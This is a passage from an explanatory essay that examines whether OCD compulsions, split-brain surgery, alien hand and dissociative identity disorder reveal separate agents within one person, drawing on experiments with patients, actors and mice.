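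Banca and colleagues suggest that the familiar actions had become valuable to the patients in themselves. If so, a compulsion could persist because performing it is satisfying or calming, not because the person has lost the ability to choose. This would be closer to competition between signals than to a habit system overriding goals. The researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether the patients enjoyed the old sequences, felt safer with them or just disliked the new ones.

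### Washing for a reason

Psychologists who treat OCD have long favoured a simpler explanation, that patients wash to prevent harm. Patients may exaggerate their responsibility for what happens, or believe that thinking about a terrible event is as bad as causing it. Given such beliefs, washing again is a sensible precaution. This explains some behaviour that habit cannot, such as going out to buy more soap when it runs out, which takes planning.

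Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, used simulations to test which mistaken beliefs would be enough to produce compulsions. They simulated cooks who worry about making their guests ill and who, at each step, can wash their hands, check them or start cooking. They varied both the facts, such as how well washing works, and the cooks' beliefs about those facts. They then compared 5,000 cooks that washed or checked repeatedly with 5,000 that did not.

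The compulsive cooks underestimated the chance that a wash would work by an average of 0.37, while the others were nearly accurate. The groups did not reliably differ in any other belief. The compulsive cooks tended to overestimate how bad the illness would be, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

A small calculation shows why doubt about washing has such a strong effect. If a cook begins with dirty hands and believes each wash works with probability p, then after n washes it believes its hands are still dirty with probability:

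(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a cook will start cooking once it thinks the probability that contamination remains is below 2%. If it believes that each wash has a probability p of 0.9 of removing the contamination, two washes are enough, because 0.1² is 1%. If it believes p is 0.53, which is 0.37 lower, it needs six washes. Dreading the illness more makes less difference. A cook that believes p is 0.9 but insists on a probability below 0.2%, ten times as strict, needs only three.

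The simulation shows that a purely goal-directed agent can behave compulsively, but it doesn't show that patients are compulsive for this reason. Repetition can also cause doubt. Rigoux and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy people who had to check something repeatedly came to distrust their own checking. And the woman at the sink says that one wash was enough, which a cook with p = 0.53 would not believe. Gillan and Robbins consider such insight in patients one of the main problems for belief-based theories.

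That objection is strong but not decisive. A patient may say that her hands are clean and still think they might not be. If she imagines that a child could die as a result, even a tiny chance could be enough to make her wash. Some patients also have much less insight than others, so the same explanation need not fit all of them.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

The experiments on people leave it unclear whether a separate habit system exists, but research on mice offers better evidence. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They recorded dopamine in the tail (rear end) of the striatum and found a signal that matched an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it.

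In simplified form, suppose H is the strength of the link between a sound and an action. Each time the mouse performs the action after hearing the sound, H changes by:

ΔH = α(1 − H)

Here α is the learning rate. Reward does not appear in the equation, so the link strengthens whenever the mouse repeats the action after the sound and weakens whenever it does something else. The table compares H with an ordinary stored value, which learns from reward. Both use a learning rate of 0.2, and the reward is worth 1. H starts at 0.5 because the mouse initially goes left half the time.

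| | Stored value of going left | Strength of the link to going left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 10 rewarded repetitions | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| After 10 more without reward | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If something keeps the mouse going left after the reward has stopped, the stored value collapses while the link gets even stronger.

Several results fit this account. The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced a familiar one and made the same movement less predictable. It did not respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in this region during the movement to one side, the mice came to favour that side as the session went on. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. The mice also did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation,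 so it does not seem to have worked as a reward.

When mice could choose freely between two ports, stimulating the ventral striatum made them prefer the port where they received stimulation, but it did not strengthen the link between a sound and a movement. Stimulating the tail of the striatum strengthened that link but had no effect on free choice.

A separate teaching signal is stronger evidence for a separate controller than persistence after devaluation. An animal with only one decision system might persist because it learns slowly, holds a false belief or still values the outcome. A controller with its own teaching signal can learn something different from the rest of the brain, and researchers can change what it learns without changing how much the animal values anything. In trained mice, silencing the tail of the striatum, where this controller is located, disrupted their choices,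 whereas silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

The repetition system cannot learn a task by itself. In simulations, a learner with only this signal kept choosing at random because it repeated what it had already been doing. Adding the signal to a learner that responds to reward made learning faster. Similarly, silencing the tail in mice had little effect until they were choosing correctly about 65% of the time. The repetition system therefore has no goal of its own. It stores whatever the animal has been doing, usually for good reasons, and would not look for another route if the usual one were blocked.

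No one knows whether such a system contributes to OCD. In the ordinary version of the task, the action the mice repeated was also the one that earned a reward, so the task did not put the two systems in conflict. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats and helps to maintain avoidance, so the origins of compulsive washing might be worth looking for there. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in this region, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

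### Compulsions and tics

A tic, such as a sudden blink, shrug or sniff, also recurs against a person's wishes. But a tic is brief and usually has no purpose the person could state. A compulsion can be long and organised, and the person can often say what she fears will happen if she stops. Redgrave and colleagues explained tics as actions that occur because the basal ganglia do not suppress them strongly enough. That explanation fits a blink much better than a washing ritual that has a fixed order and that the person restarts after a mistake.

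Tics and compulsions are not always clearly distinct. Many people with tics feel an uncomfortable urge beforehand and can hold the movement back for a while, and some people with OCD repeat an act until it feels "just right", without fearing any particular event. Gillan and Robbins suggest that the urges in both conditions may come from overlearned links between situations and responses. They also note that drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor work especially well in OCD patients who also have tics.

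## Does cutting the link between the hemispheres create two agents?

After surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres, some people can't say why their left hand has just picked up a spoon, whereas the woman at the sink knows what her hands are doing, even if she wishes they would stop. If any human being contains two agents, each with its own information and goals, split-brain patients are the obvious candidates.

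Callosotomy cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) explains that surgeons do this to stop epileptic activity from spreading from one half of the brain to the other. They reserve it for severe epilepsy that drugs don't control, and it often helps a great deal. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes four patients. Two had no more seizures, a third had 98% fewer, and the fourth had 20% fewer of the sudden falls that the surgery is meant to prevent.

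### Showing something to half a brain

The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives what she sees to the right. This is true of each eye, so closing one makes no difference. Each hemisphere also receives touch from the opposite hand and has most of the control over it. In most people, the left hemisphere alone produces speech. Normally this division doesn't matter, because the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres almost at once.

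In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found a way to keep information in one hemisphere in patients who had undergone the surgery. The patient stares at a central point while a picture appears to the left or right for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes towards it. If a spoon appears on the right, she names it. If it appears on the left, she says she saw nothing, but her left hand can pick a spoon out of a set of objects.

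de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, recount a famous case in which a patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he had no idea why. In another experiment, Joe played a guessing game with himself. A digit appeared on the left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to tell him to guess higher or lower until he got it right. This looks like two agents talking to each other. But de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the game simply helped him find the word.

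Another patient, J.W., saw "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides and drew a bow and arrow with his left hand. This drawing doesn't show whether he combined the words, because a bow and an arrow drawn separately would look the same. When he instead saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

### Can either hand answer for either side?

For decades, textbooks described a complete division, in which the left hand and right hemisphere dealt with the left side of the visual field, and the right hand, speech and left hemisphere dealt with the right. According to a research summary from Oxford University Press (2017), the early observations could not show whether the division was complete or just large. If it was incomplete, the surgery might not have produced two independent conscious agents.

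In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested this in two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. They varied where a stimulus appeared and whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. Whichever way they answered, the patients did far better than chance at reporting where stimuli were, how they were oriented and what they were. The textbook account predicts that they would fail when using the right hand or speech to report anything on the left. The finding held when the patients were highly confident, which suggests that they were not just guessing from something they had not consciously seen.

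However, the patients could not tell whether a stimulus on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person, who can respond to stimuli on either side with either hand or with speech.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) offers three other explanations. Connections deeper in the brain, which the surgery spares, might carry crude information about where something is. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side, so the hemisphere that received the stimulus might have moved either hand. J.W.'s left hand, for example, drew the dog although only his left hemisphere had received that word. Neither of these two explanations easily accounts for how patients could correctly say what appeared on the left.

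For those cases, Volz and colleagues suggested cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a small signal that the other can detect, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. A patient called L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until a number stood out. In the same research, patients choosing between two numbers took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to answer when the number appeared on the left.

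Pinto and colleagues had replied that cross-cueing could carry very little information. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, put the limit at about one bit, enough to choose between two possibilities. Identifying one of eight numbers takes three bits (2³ = 8), yet L.B. managed it. A signal that only means "stop here" can pick out any number on a list if the person counts through the list until the signal comes. Cross-cueing is therefore limited more in speed than in the amount of information it can carry, so response times are important. Volz and colleagues complained that the 2017 study did not report them for the spoken answers. When patients answered by hand, there was no reliable delay, though each hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side could explain that.

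Older data on response times don't all support cross-cueing. Johnson (1980) found that four split-brain patients were slower to name most items on the left than on the right, as cross-cueing predicts. But they were equally fast on both sides when they only had to sort items into categories, such as odd or even.

Pinto and colleagues' 2023 study also tested whether one patient, D.D.C., could tell if two shapes were the same or different. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, but he was highly confident on 52% of trials. When both were on the same side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21%. He remarked that the task was easier with the shapes on opposite sides, so he evidently didn't notice that anything was missing.

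In a second experiment, D.D.C. saw a square or circle on one side, followed by a question mark or an X on either side. The question mark meant he should report the shape, and the X meant he should choose X. He could do this even when the shape and the symbol appeared on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberate thought remains unified although automatic comparison is split. But choosing between a square and a circle takes only one bit, so by their own estimate cross-cueing could have been enough.

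The 2020 review is especially useful because Pinto and Volz both co-wrote it. They agree that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view and report it with either hand or in speech. Patients can also judge whether two lines on opposite sides would join up, and whether two successive dots seem to move, but most can't compare shapes or objects on opposite sides. So perception is largely split, while the control of responses seems unified in at least some conditions. This could mean there are two agents who coordinate, or one agent whose experience is badly integrated, like a film with the sound out of sync. The review concludes that the evidence doesn't settle which.

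### A centimetre of fibres

In December 2025, Bekir and colleagues, including Gazzaniga and Volz, reported tests of four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them (N.R., T.J. and L.J.) but, for technical reasons, had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back in the fourth (B.T.). The table shows how many answers each patient got right. In the touch test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on the same hand or the matching place on the other hand.

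| Test | B.T. (1 cm left) | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers are on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locate a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
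| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The three patients with complete cuts did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task and badly when information had to cross between hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues think this confirms the classic account and counts against Pinto's. T.J.'s touch results are very convincing, since guessing would have given her about 7 or 8 right out of 30.

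Some of the other results are weaker. The researchers counted B.T. as able to name objects held in the left hand and N.R. as unable to, but B.T. named 4 out of 5 and N.R. named 3. N.R. also copied patterns of coloured blocks perfectly with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

These tests also differ from Pinto's in two ways. In the finger-counting test, patients answered only in speech, so it doesn't show whether either hand could have answered for either side. The three patients had also had surgery within the previous three years. Discover notes that both of Pinto's 2017 patients had theirs decades earlier, which might have given their brains time to find other routes.

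The fibres B.T. kept usually carry visual information, so Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed every test. All four patients still had their deeper connections, so those connections alone were not enough to make the other three perform like B.T.

In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues report brain scans that fit this. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some of the fibres, even when only a centimetre was left, but not in patients with complete cuts. B.T. may have needed time to adapt. He was tested about six years after surgery, whereas earlier patients with similar remnants showed some signs of disconnection when tested within six months.

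### Missing information and conflicting goals

In most split-brain experiments, the two hemispheres have different information but aren't pursuing different goals. They are like two colleagues without phones who are looking for the same lost dog in different streets. Each knows things that the other doesn't, and they may both search the same garden, but neither is working against the other. For example, when T.J. held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although the touch test showed that the hand had normal feeling.

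The hemispheres can even help each other by working separately. In a 1994 experiment that Volz and colleagues describe, split-brain patients found a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side. Healthy people gained nothing from the same arrangement. The patients seemed to run two searches at once, but for the same target.

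The best-known hint of separate goals comes from P.S., a teenage patient whose right hemisphere had unusually good language. In the 1970s, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga asked him what job he wanted. He said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they showed the key part of the question only in his left visual field, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" in letter tiles. The difference is striking, but it may not reflect separate goals, since many teenagers would give two different answers if asked twice.

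### When the hands fight

In some patients, the hands seem to oppose each other. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes a woman whose corpus callosum was damaged by a burst blood vessel. When she opened the wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other hand would shut it. Neurologists use the term alien hand for a hand that makes apparently purposeful movements against its owner's will.

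*Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) reviews the main forms of the condition. Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe can make the opposite hand grasp whatever is within reach. Damage further back in the brain can make a hand with poor sensation drift or hit the patient. Damage to the corpus callosum is more likely to make one hand undo what the other has done. One patient's hand fought for the steering wheel while he was driving safely with the other.

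Alien hand is uncommon even in people with the relevant damage. Doctors at one hospital found it in five of 157 people (about 3%) whose strokes affected the corpus callosum. *Dr. Strangelove demystified* (Helmstaedter et al., 2021) reports permanent conflict between the hands in three of 18 patients who had callosotomies, though Mark's review gives the total as 15. That rate is much higher, but it comes from a small group at a single centre.

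All three of Helmstaedter's patients were naturally left-handed and had language in both hemispheres, though more in the left. Helmstaedter and colleagues suggest that cutting the corpus callosum separated the hemisphere dominant for language from the one dominant for using the hands. The patients then lost both deliberate control of the left hand and the usual suppression of opposing movements. In most people, alien hand after a sudden brain injury goes away within a year. The woman with the wardrobe had only occasional trouble two and a half years later, usually under stress.

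The lack of a corpus callosum, the main link between the hemispheres, can't be the whole cause of conflict between a person's hands. *Alien Hand, Restless Brain* describes a patient who was born without one. His hands began to conflict only after a prolonged epileptic seizure, and the conflict disappeared over two years, although he still had no corpus callosum.

*Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a man with a damaged corpus callosum. When someone told him to do something, his right hand began and his left hand helped. Once they had finished, his left hand began to undo the result, and his right hand helped with that too. The cycle repeated until someone restrained him. This happened when he followed an instruction or copied someone, but not when he acted on his own initiative. If each hand belonged to a rival agent,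 the right hand should not have helped to undo its own work.

Mark thinks that the opposing hand may be reacting by reflex to what the other hand does, rather than following a plan based on the patient's needs. When several patients were asked to do something with the right hand, the left hand began the action first. This resembles the behavior of the rats that bit anything touching their whiskers once experimenters had removed the brake on that response. Mark admits that the reflex explanation leaves a good deal unexplained, including why the movements are so often exact opposites. To test whether the hand had a goal of its own, a researcher could lock the wardrobe door open and see whether the hand found another way to keep the woman from her clothes.

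### Why daily life goes smoothly

The surgeon Joseph Bogen remarked on the "social ordinariness" of split-brain patients. Apart from some odd incidents soon after the operation, they seem to behave normally, and they report feeling unchanged. Part of the reason is that in everyday life patients move their eyes and head, so both hemispheres soon receive the information that matters. Laboratory experiments go to great lengths to prevent this.

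Sharing one body also helps, as it does for a hungry and thirsty animal, and both hemispheres receive information about where the patient is. The surgery leaves the hypothalamus intact, so signals of hunger and thirst can presumably still affect both sides. The hemispheres also share the patient's memories from before the operation, and either one can recognise a photograph of her face as her own.

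Pinto and colleagues argue that patients who manage this well have no reason to learn elaborate cross-cueing. Volz and colleagues disagree, because a driver may have to react to something that appears suddenly on one side. As de Haan and colleagues note, nobody has systematically observed these patients' everyday behaviour in much detail, so small conflicts could easily go unreported.

### The interpreter

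P.S. also took part in a famous experiment on how people explain their own behaviour. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a snow shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

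The answer came from his left hemisphere, which had received the image of the claw but not the image of the snow. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes up a plausible explanation for whatever the person does. Such an explanation is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something.

In Bekir and colleagues' study, T.J. gave a similar explanation when her right hand could not even arrange four blocks in a square. She said that something was wrong with her vision. Copying block patterns usually depends more on the right hemisphere, and her left hand then quickly copied five of six patterns correctly.

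Both explanations were reasonable guesses. Someone who had seen only a claw, and whose hand had just pointed to a shovel, could sensibly connect the two with a dirty chicken shed. Gazzaniga's interpreter may therefore be just the ordinary ability to guess at causes, applied to oneself. The problem is that the patient doesn't experience her explanation as a guess. This requires only that she lack access to the real cause of her action, which need not be another agent.

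### Healthy people do it too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people with undivided brains often misreport their reasons. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it, almost all denied it had made any difference.

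Some critics have objected that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and liked the last pair best, in which case the order mattered more than the position. The shoppers would still have been wrong about why they chose that pair.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more dramatic example in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they often explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

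Many of the people probably had no strong preference between the faces, and they might notice more swaps if the choice mattered to them. But their explanations still show that someone whose hemispheres are connected can give a fluent, sincere and false reason, much as a language model can produce a false account of how it reached an answer. Fischman's cocaine users, who said they were trying both buttons equally, may have made the same kind of mistake. So a false explanation is very weak evidence for a hidden agent.

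### One mind or two?

Sperry thought the surgery left two separate streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. Volz and colleagues broadly agree, because the right hemisphere can match pictures to words, remember them and direct the left hand even though the patient can't say anything about it. They find it hard to believe that this could happen without consciousness.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that we cannot assign split-brain patients any whole number of minds. The right hemisphere's behavior is too intelligent to be mindless, but patients are too well coordinated in daily life to be two people. It also seems arbitrary to suppose that a second mind exists only during experiments. Nagel concluded that the ordinary idea of a single mind may not apply to these patients, and perhaps fits the rest of us less well than we think.

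Tim Bayne, another philosopher, argues that patients have a single stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as their attention moves. This would explain why patients rarely seem to be two people at once. The double-speed searches are hard to reconcile with this view, since both hemispheres seemed to be working at the same time. But healthy brains do a lot of unconscious work in parallel, so Bayne can reply that at least one of the searches was unconscious.

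Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere can think and act, but neither thinks of itself as someone distinct from the other. On this view, the patient's sincere claim to be one person is only weak evidence against her having two minds, since both minds would make the same claim.

de Haan and colleagues, who include both Bayne and Schechter, suggest asking the two hemispheres to make a free choice at the same time. Patients would choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice separately from each hemisphere. If two minds chose independently and at random, they should agree only 25% of the time, whereas a single mind should always agree with itself.

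However, two minds might often agree because they have the same tastes. If each hemisphere independently chose the same favourite from four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they would agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of trials. Researchers would have to compare the observed agreement with the rate expected if each hemisphere chose independently according to its preferences.

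Even a clear result might not settle how many streams of consciousness there are. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts share information, implies that cutting the corpus callosum produces two. Recurrent processing theory, in which consciousness doesn't depend on being able to report it, allows for one. Whether there are two agents is slightly easier to determine because it depends on what each hemisphere does. Researchers could offer each hemisphere the same choices over many weeks and look for lasting differences in preference. If they found any, they could block one hemisphere's usual route to what it preferred, as with the wardrobe door.

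## Are dissociative identities separate agents?

Split-brain patients report feeling unchanged, although surgery has separated some of what their two hemispheres know. People with dissociative identity disorder (DID) feel that they are more than one person without having had any such surgery. One identity may say she knows nothing about what another did that morning. If that is true, the identities have different information, which is one of the conditions for being separate agents.

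### What patients report

DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines dissociative identity disorder (DID) as having two or more distinct identity states, with disruptions in sense of self, memory and behaviour. The person also has memory gaps beyond ordinary forgetting, and the symptoms cause distress or make it hard to function (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025, *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*). *The Diagnostic Odyssey of Dissociative Identity Disorder* adds that the diagnosis does not apply if cultural practices, drugs or a medical condition explain the symptoms. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, treats memory gaps as typical but not essential (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026, *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*).

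Huntjens (2003) reports in *Apparent Amnesia* that between 95 and 100% of patients describe blank spells during which another identity was in control. A patient's taste in food or clothes may change suddenly and then change back, and an adult may feel that she is a child. But *Recognizing Trauma-related Dissociation Behind Psychotic Phenomena* notes that most patients are aware of their other identities and may hear them comment or criticise.

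The diagnosis depends on these reports, since the standard interviews don't require anyone to see the patient change identity. Roepke and colleagues think the DID diagnosis hasn't been validated well enough, partly because it overlaps so much with better-studied disorders. Between 81% and 100% of DID patients also meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

### Three explanations

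According to the **trauma model**, some children learn to dissociate to survive severe abuse or neglect. In a version called structural dissociation, trauma prevents the child from developing a single integrated personality. "Emotional" parts hold the traumatic memories, while "apparently normal" parts get on with daily life without them. This version predicts real memory barriers between the parts. Whichever part is in control should act on what it knows, and a detail known only to another part should mean nothing to it.

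According to the **sociocognitive model**, patients come to believe they are made up of several parts. They may get the idea from films, books and websites, or from a therapist who interprets their changing emotions as identities. The patient's suffering is real and she may sincerely believe the explanation, so this is not an accusation of faking. On this account, one person is in control throughout and acts as she expects each identity to act, and her memory should work normally whatever she believes about it.

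The **schema mode model** is based on modes, which are temporary combinations of emotion, thought and behaviour that everyone has. A person might be harshly self-critical at one moment and feel like a helpless child at another. In DID, the shifts are more abrupt and extreme, and in some modes the patient avoids painful memories. This model also predicts that memory is shared across modes and that a single person is in control, though what she attends to and tries to avoid changes with her mode.

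The models have become more similar. Proponents of recent versions of the sociocognitive model accept that patients may have experienced childhood trauma, but don't assume that it directly caused their dissociation. Evidence of trauma therefore does little to decide between the models, and experiments on memory are more useful. *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*, a 2026 review, still describes the personality states as "each with its own memories and emotional experiences".

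### Detecting recognition without asking about it

A patient who says she can't remember something may be unable or unwilling to remember it, or mistaken about her own memory. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tried to avoid relying on patients' own reports by using a concealed information test, in which response times can show signs of recognition.

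Each patient chose two identities, one that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both answered 20 questions about themselves, such as their favourite food and the names of their best friends. The amnesic identity also tried to answer for the other identity. Two weeks later, the amnesic identity memorised three new target words, such as "pancakes". She then had to press "yes" for those words and "no" for everything else, within 800 milliseconds.

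The words that required a "no" included some of her own details, some of the other identity's, and irrelevant words. People are slower to reject a personally meaningful word because it grabs their attention. If the other identity's details meant nothing to her, she should have rejected them as quickly as the irrelevant words.

Huntjens and colleagues also tested 27 healthy controls, as well as 23 amateur actors who had invented two identities and practised switching between them for a week. They told the actors to hide any recognition of the other identity's details. The controls had only one identity, so they saw extra irrelevant words in place of another identity's details. The table shows average response times in milliseconds.

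| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Tested identity's own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 461 | 487 | 491 |
| Actors (23) | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Controls (27) | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The patients took 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's details than to reject irrelevant words (p = 0.021). Rejecting their own details took only slightly longer than rejecting the other identity's. Whatever controlled their responses evidently had access to the other identity's information, even though the patients reported amnesia for it.

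The test can't show whether the patients were sincere. The actors, who knew the details and were pretending not to, slowed down by the same 26 milliseconds. Huntjens and colleagues think the patients didn't realise they had access to the information. That is plausible, but response times would look much the same if they did realise it.

Nine patients is also a very small group. Two others had started the study, but one found switching on demand too strenuous and one did not report amnesia for the other identity's details. The patients responded more slowly to their own details, which should have been the easiest effect to find, but even this slowing was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

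Someone who thinks the amnesia is real could argue that the other identity's details affected the patients only through implicit memory, which influences behaviour without conscious recollection. Huntjens and colleagues reply that the details should then have felt somewhat familiar, but patients did not rate them as reliably more relevant to themselves than irrelevant words. This reply is weak because the patients did rate the details higher, at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 2.6 for irrelevant words, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in a study of nine people.

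But even if identities shared only implicit memory, they would not be sealed off from each other. T.J., a split-brain patient who could rarely match a touch on one hand with the other, shows how a person behaves when information really doesn't get across.

### Recognising what another identity did

In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) asked patients directly about new experiences. In the first experiment, one identity listened to a story about being at home or in a park and imagined being there. The patient then switched, and the other identity heard the other story. After about 45 minutes, the first identity tried to recall both stories and said whether she recognised sentences from them. The second experiment replaced the stories with real activities, such as drawing shapes, filling cups with water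 and folding paper.

The tested identity had experienced the first story or set of activities, and the other identity had experienced the second. The researchers compared the patients with actors, with people who had received only the first, and with people who had received both. They offered a $50 voucher to the actor who imitated DID most convincingly. The table shows the percentage of details that each group recognised.

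| Group (number in each experiment) | First story | Second story | First activities | Second activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (12, 14) | 67 | 35 | 79 | 38 |
| Actors (14, 16) | 83 | 1 | 92 | 3 |
| Received the first set only (21, 21) | 86 | 2 | 89 | 10 |
| Received both sets (20, 20) | 84 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

The patients recognised far more of the other identity's experiences than people who had never had those experiences. They said yes to only 1 to 4% of false details, so they weren't just guessing. The actors, unlike the patients, denied almost everything. This difference is some evidence against deliberate faking, although a person could fake amnesia less thoroughly than an actor competing for a prize.

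The transfer was only partial, and it varied a lot between patients. Their recognition of the second story averaged 35%, and *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2026) raised the published standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.36. A spread that large means some patients recognised very little of the story and others recognised most of it.

Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation based on patients' beliefs about their memory. A patient convinced she can't remember what another identity did may not search for the memory. If it comes to mind anyway, she may take it to be the other identity's memory.

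Patients recalled 40% as much of the other identity's story as of their own, and recognised 52% as much. For the activities, the figures were 45% and 48%. These results give little support to the idea that patients mainly fail to search for the other identity's memories, because recognition requires less searching than recall and should then be much better. The results would fit better if patients disowned memories that did come to mind, or if they had some real difficulty retrieving them, since either would lower recall and recognition alike.

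### Patients and actors in the scanner

Researchers who favour the trauma model have often scanned the brains of patients and actors to try to show that DID isn't acting. *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* (Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 patients with 16 actors, 16 people with PTSD and 16 healthy people. Participants watched a series of items and responded when one matched the item a set number of steps earlier.

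Patients responded about 76 milliseconds more slowly in a trauma-related identity than in a neutral one, and the actors slowed down by almost the same amount. But the patients missed more targets in their trauma-related identity, and the actors did not. Vissia and colleagues suggest that the actors may not have known that missing targets was part of the role. The patients' brain activity differed from the actors', but it did not differ significantly between the patients' two identities.

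*Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues, December 2025) reported on 14 patients, 14 actors and 28 paired controls (14 healthy and 14 with PTSD). Each participant saw individually chosen words, including some related to their own trauma. In one task, they judged whether a word was relevant to them. In the other, they only judged whether it contained a capital letter, as in "asSault".

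The patients were slower than both comparison groups. Areas at the front and top of their brains were more active when they judged a word's relevance than when they looked for a capital letter. Strouza and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They interpret the result as an effort to avoid traumatic information, and as further evidence that patients' experiences are authentic. But they also say the extra frontal activity did not depend on which identity the patient was in, so it is poor evidence that the identities are distinct.

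*Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024), from the same research group, is more informative about memory. Patients in a trauma-avoidant identity responded equally fast to that identity's trauma words and to those of a trauma-related identity. The researchers proposed replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance". So researchers on both sides of the dispute about trauma have found that information passes between identities.

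### Why a failed imitation does not reveal a second agent

If trained actors can't reproduce what patients do, patients probably aren't just acting, but that doesn't show that their identities are separate agents. An actor playing a grieving widow would also differ from a real widow in a scanner, but that wouldn't mean the widow contains two agents. Patients differ from healthy actors in many ways, including trauma, PTSD and medication, and they have had much longer to develop their identities. The patients in the 2012 experiment had been in treatment for DID for nearly nine years on average, while the actors had practised for a week.

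*Hierarchical consciousness* cites brain scans that actors could not imitate as evidence that distinct "alters" coexist in one person. Research on functional neurological disorder, in which people may lose control of a limb without feigning it, suggests that such scans may show only that the symptoms are not feigned. *Imaging biomarkers in functional neurological disorders* describes scans that also count against feigning, but it attributes the symptoms to disrupted control of movement, which does not require a second agent.

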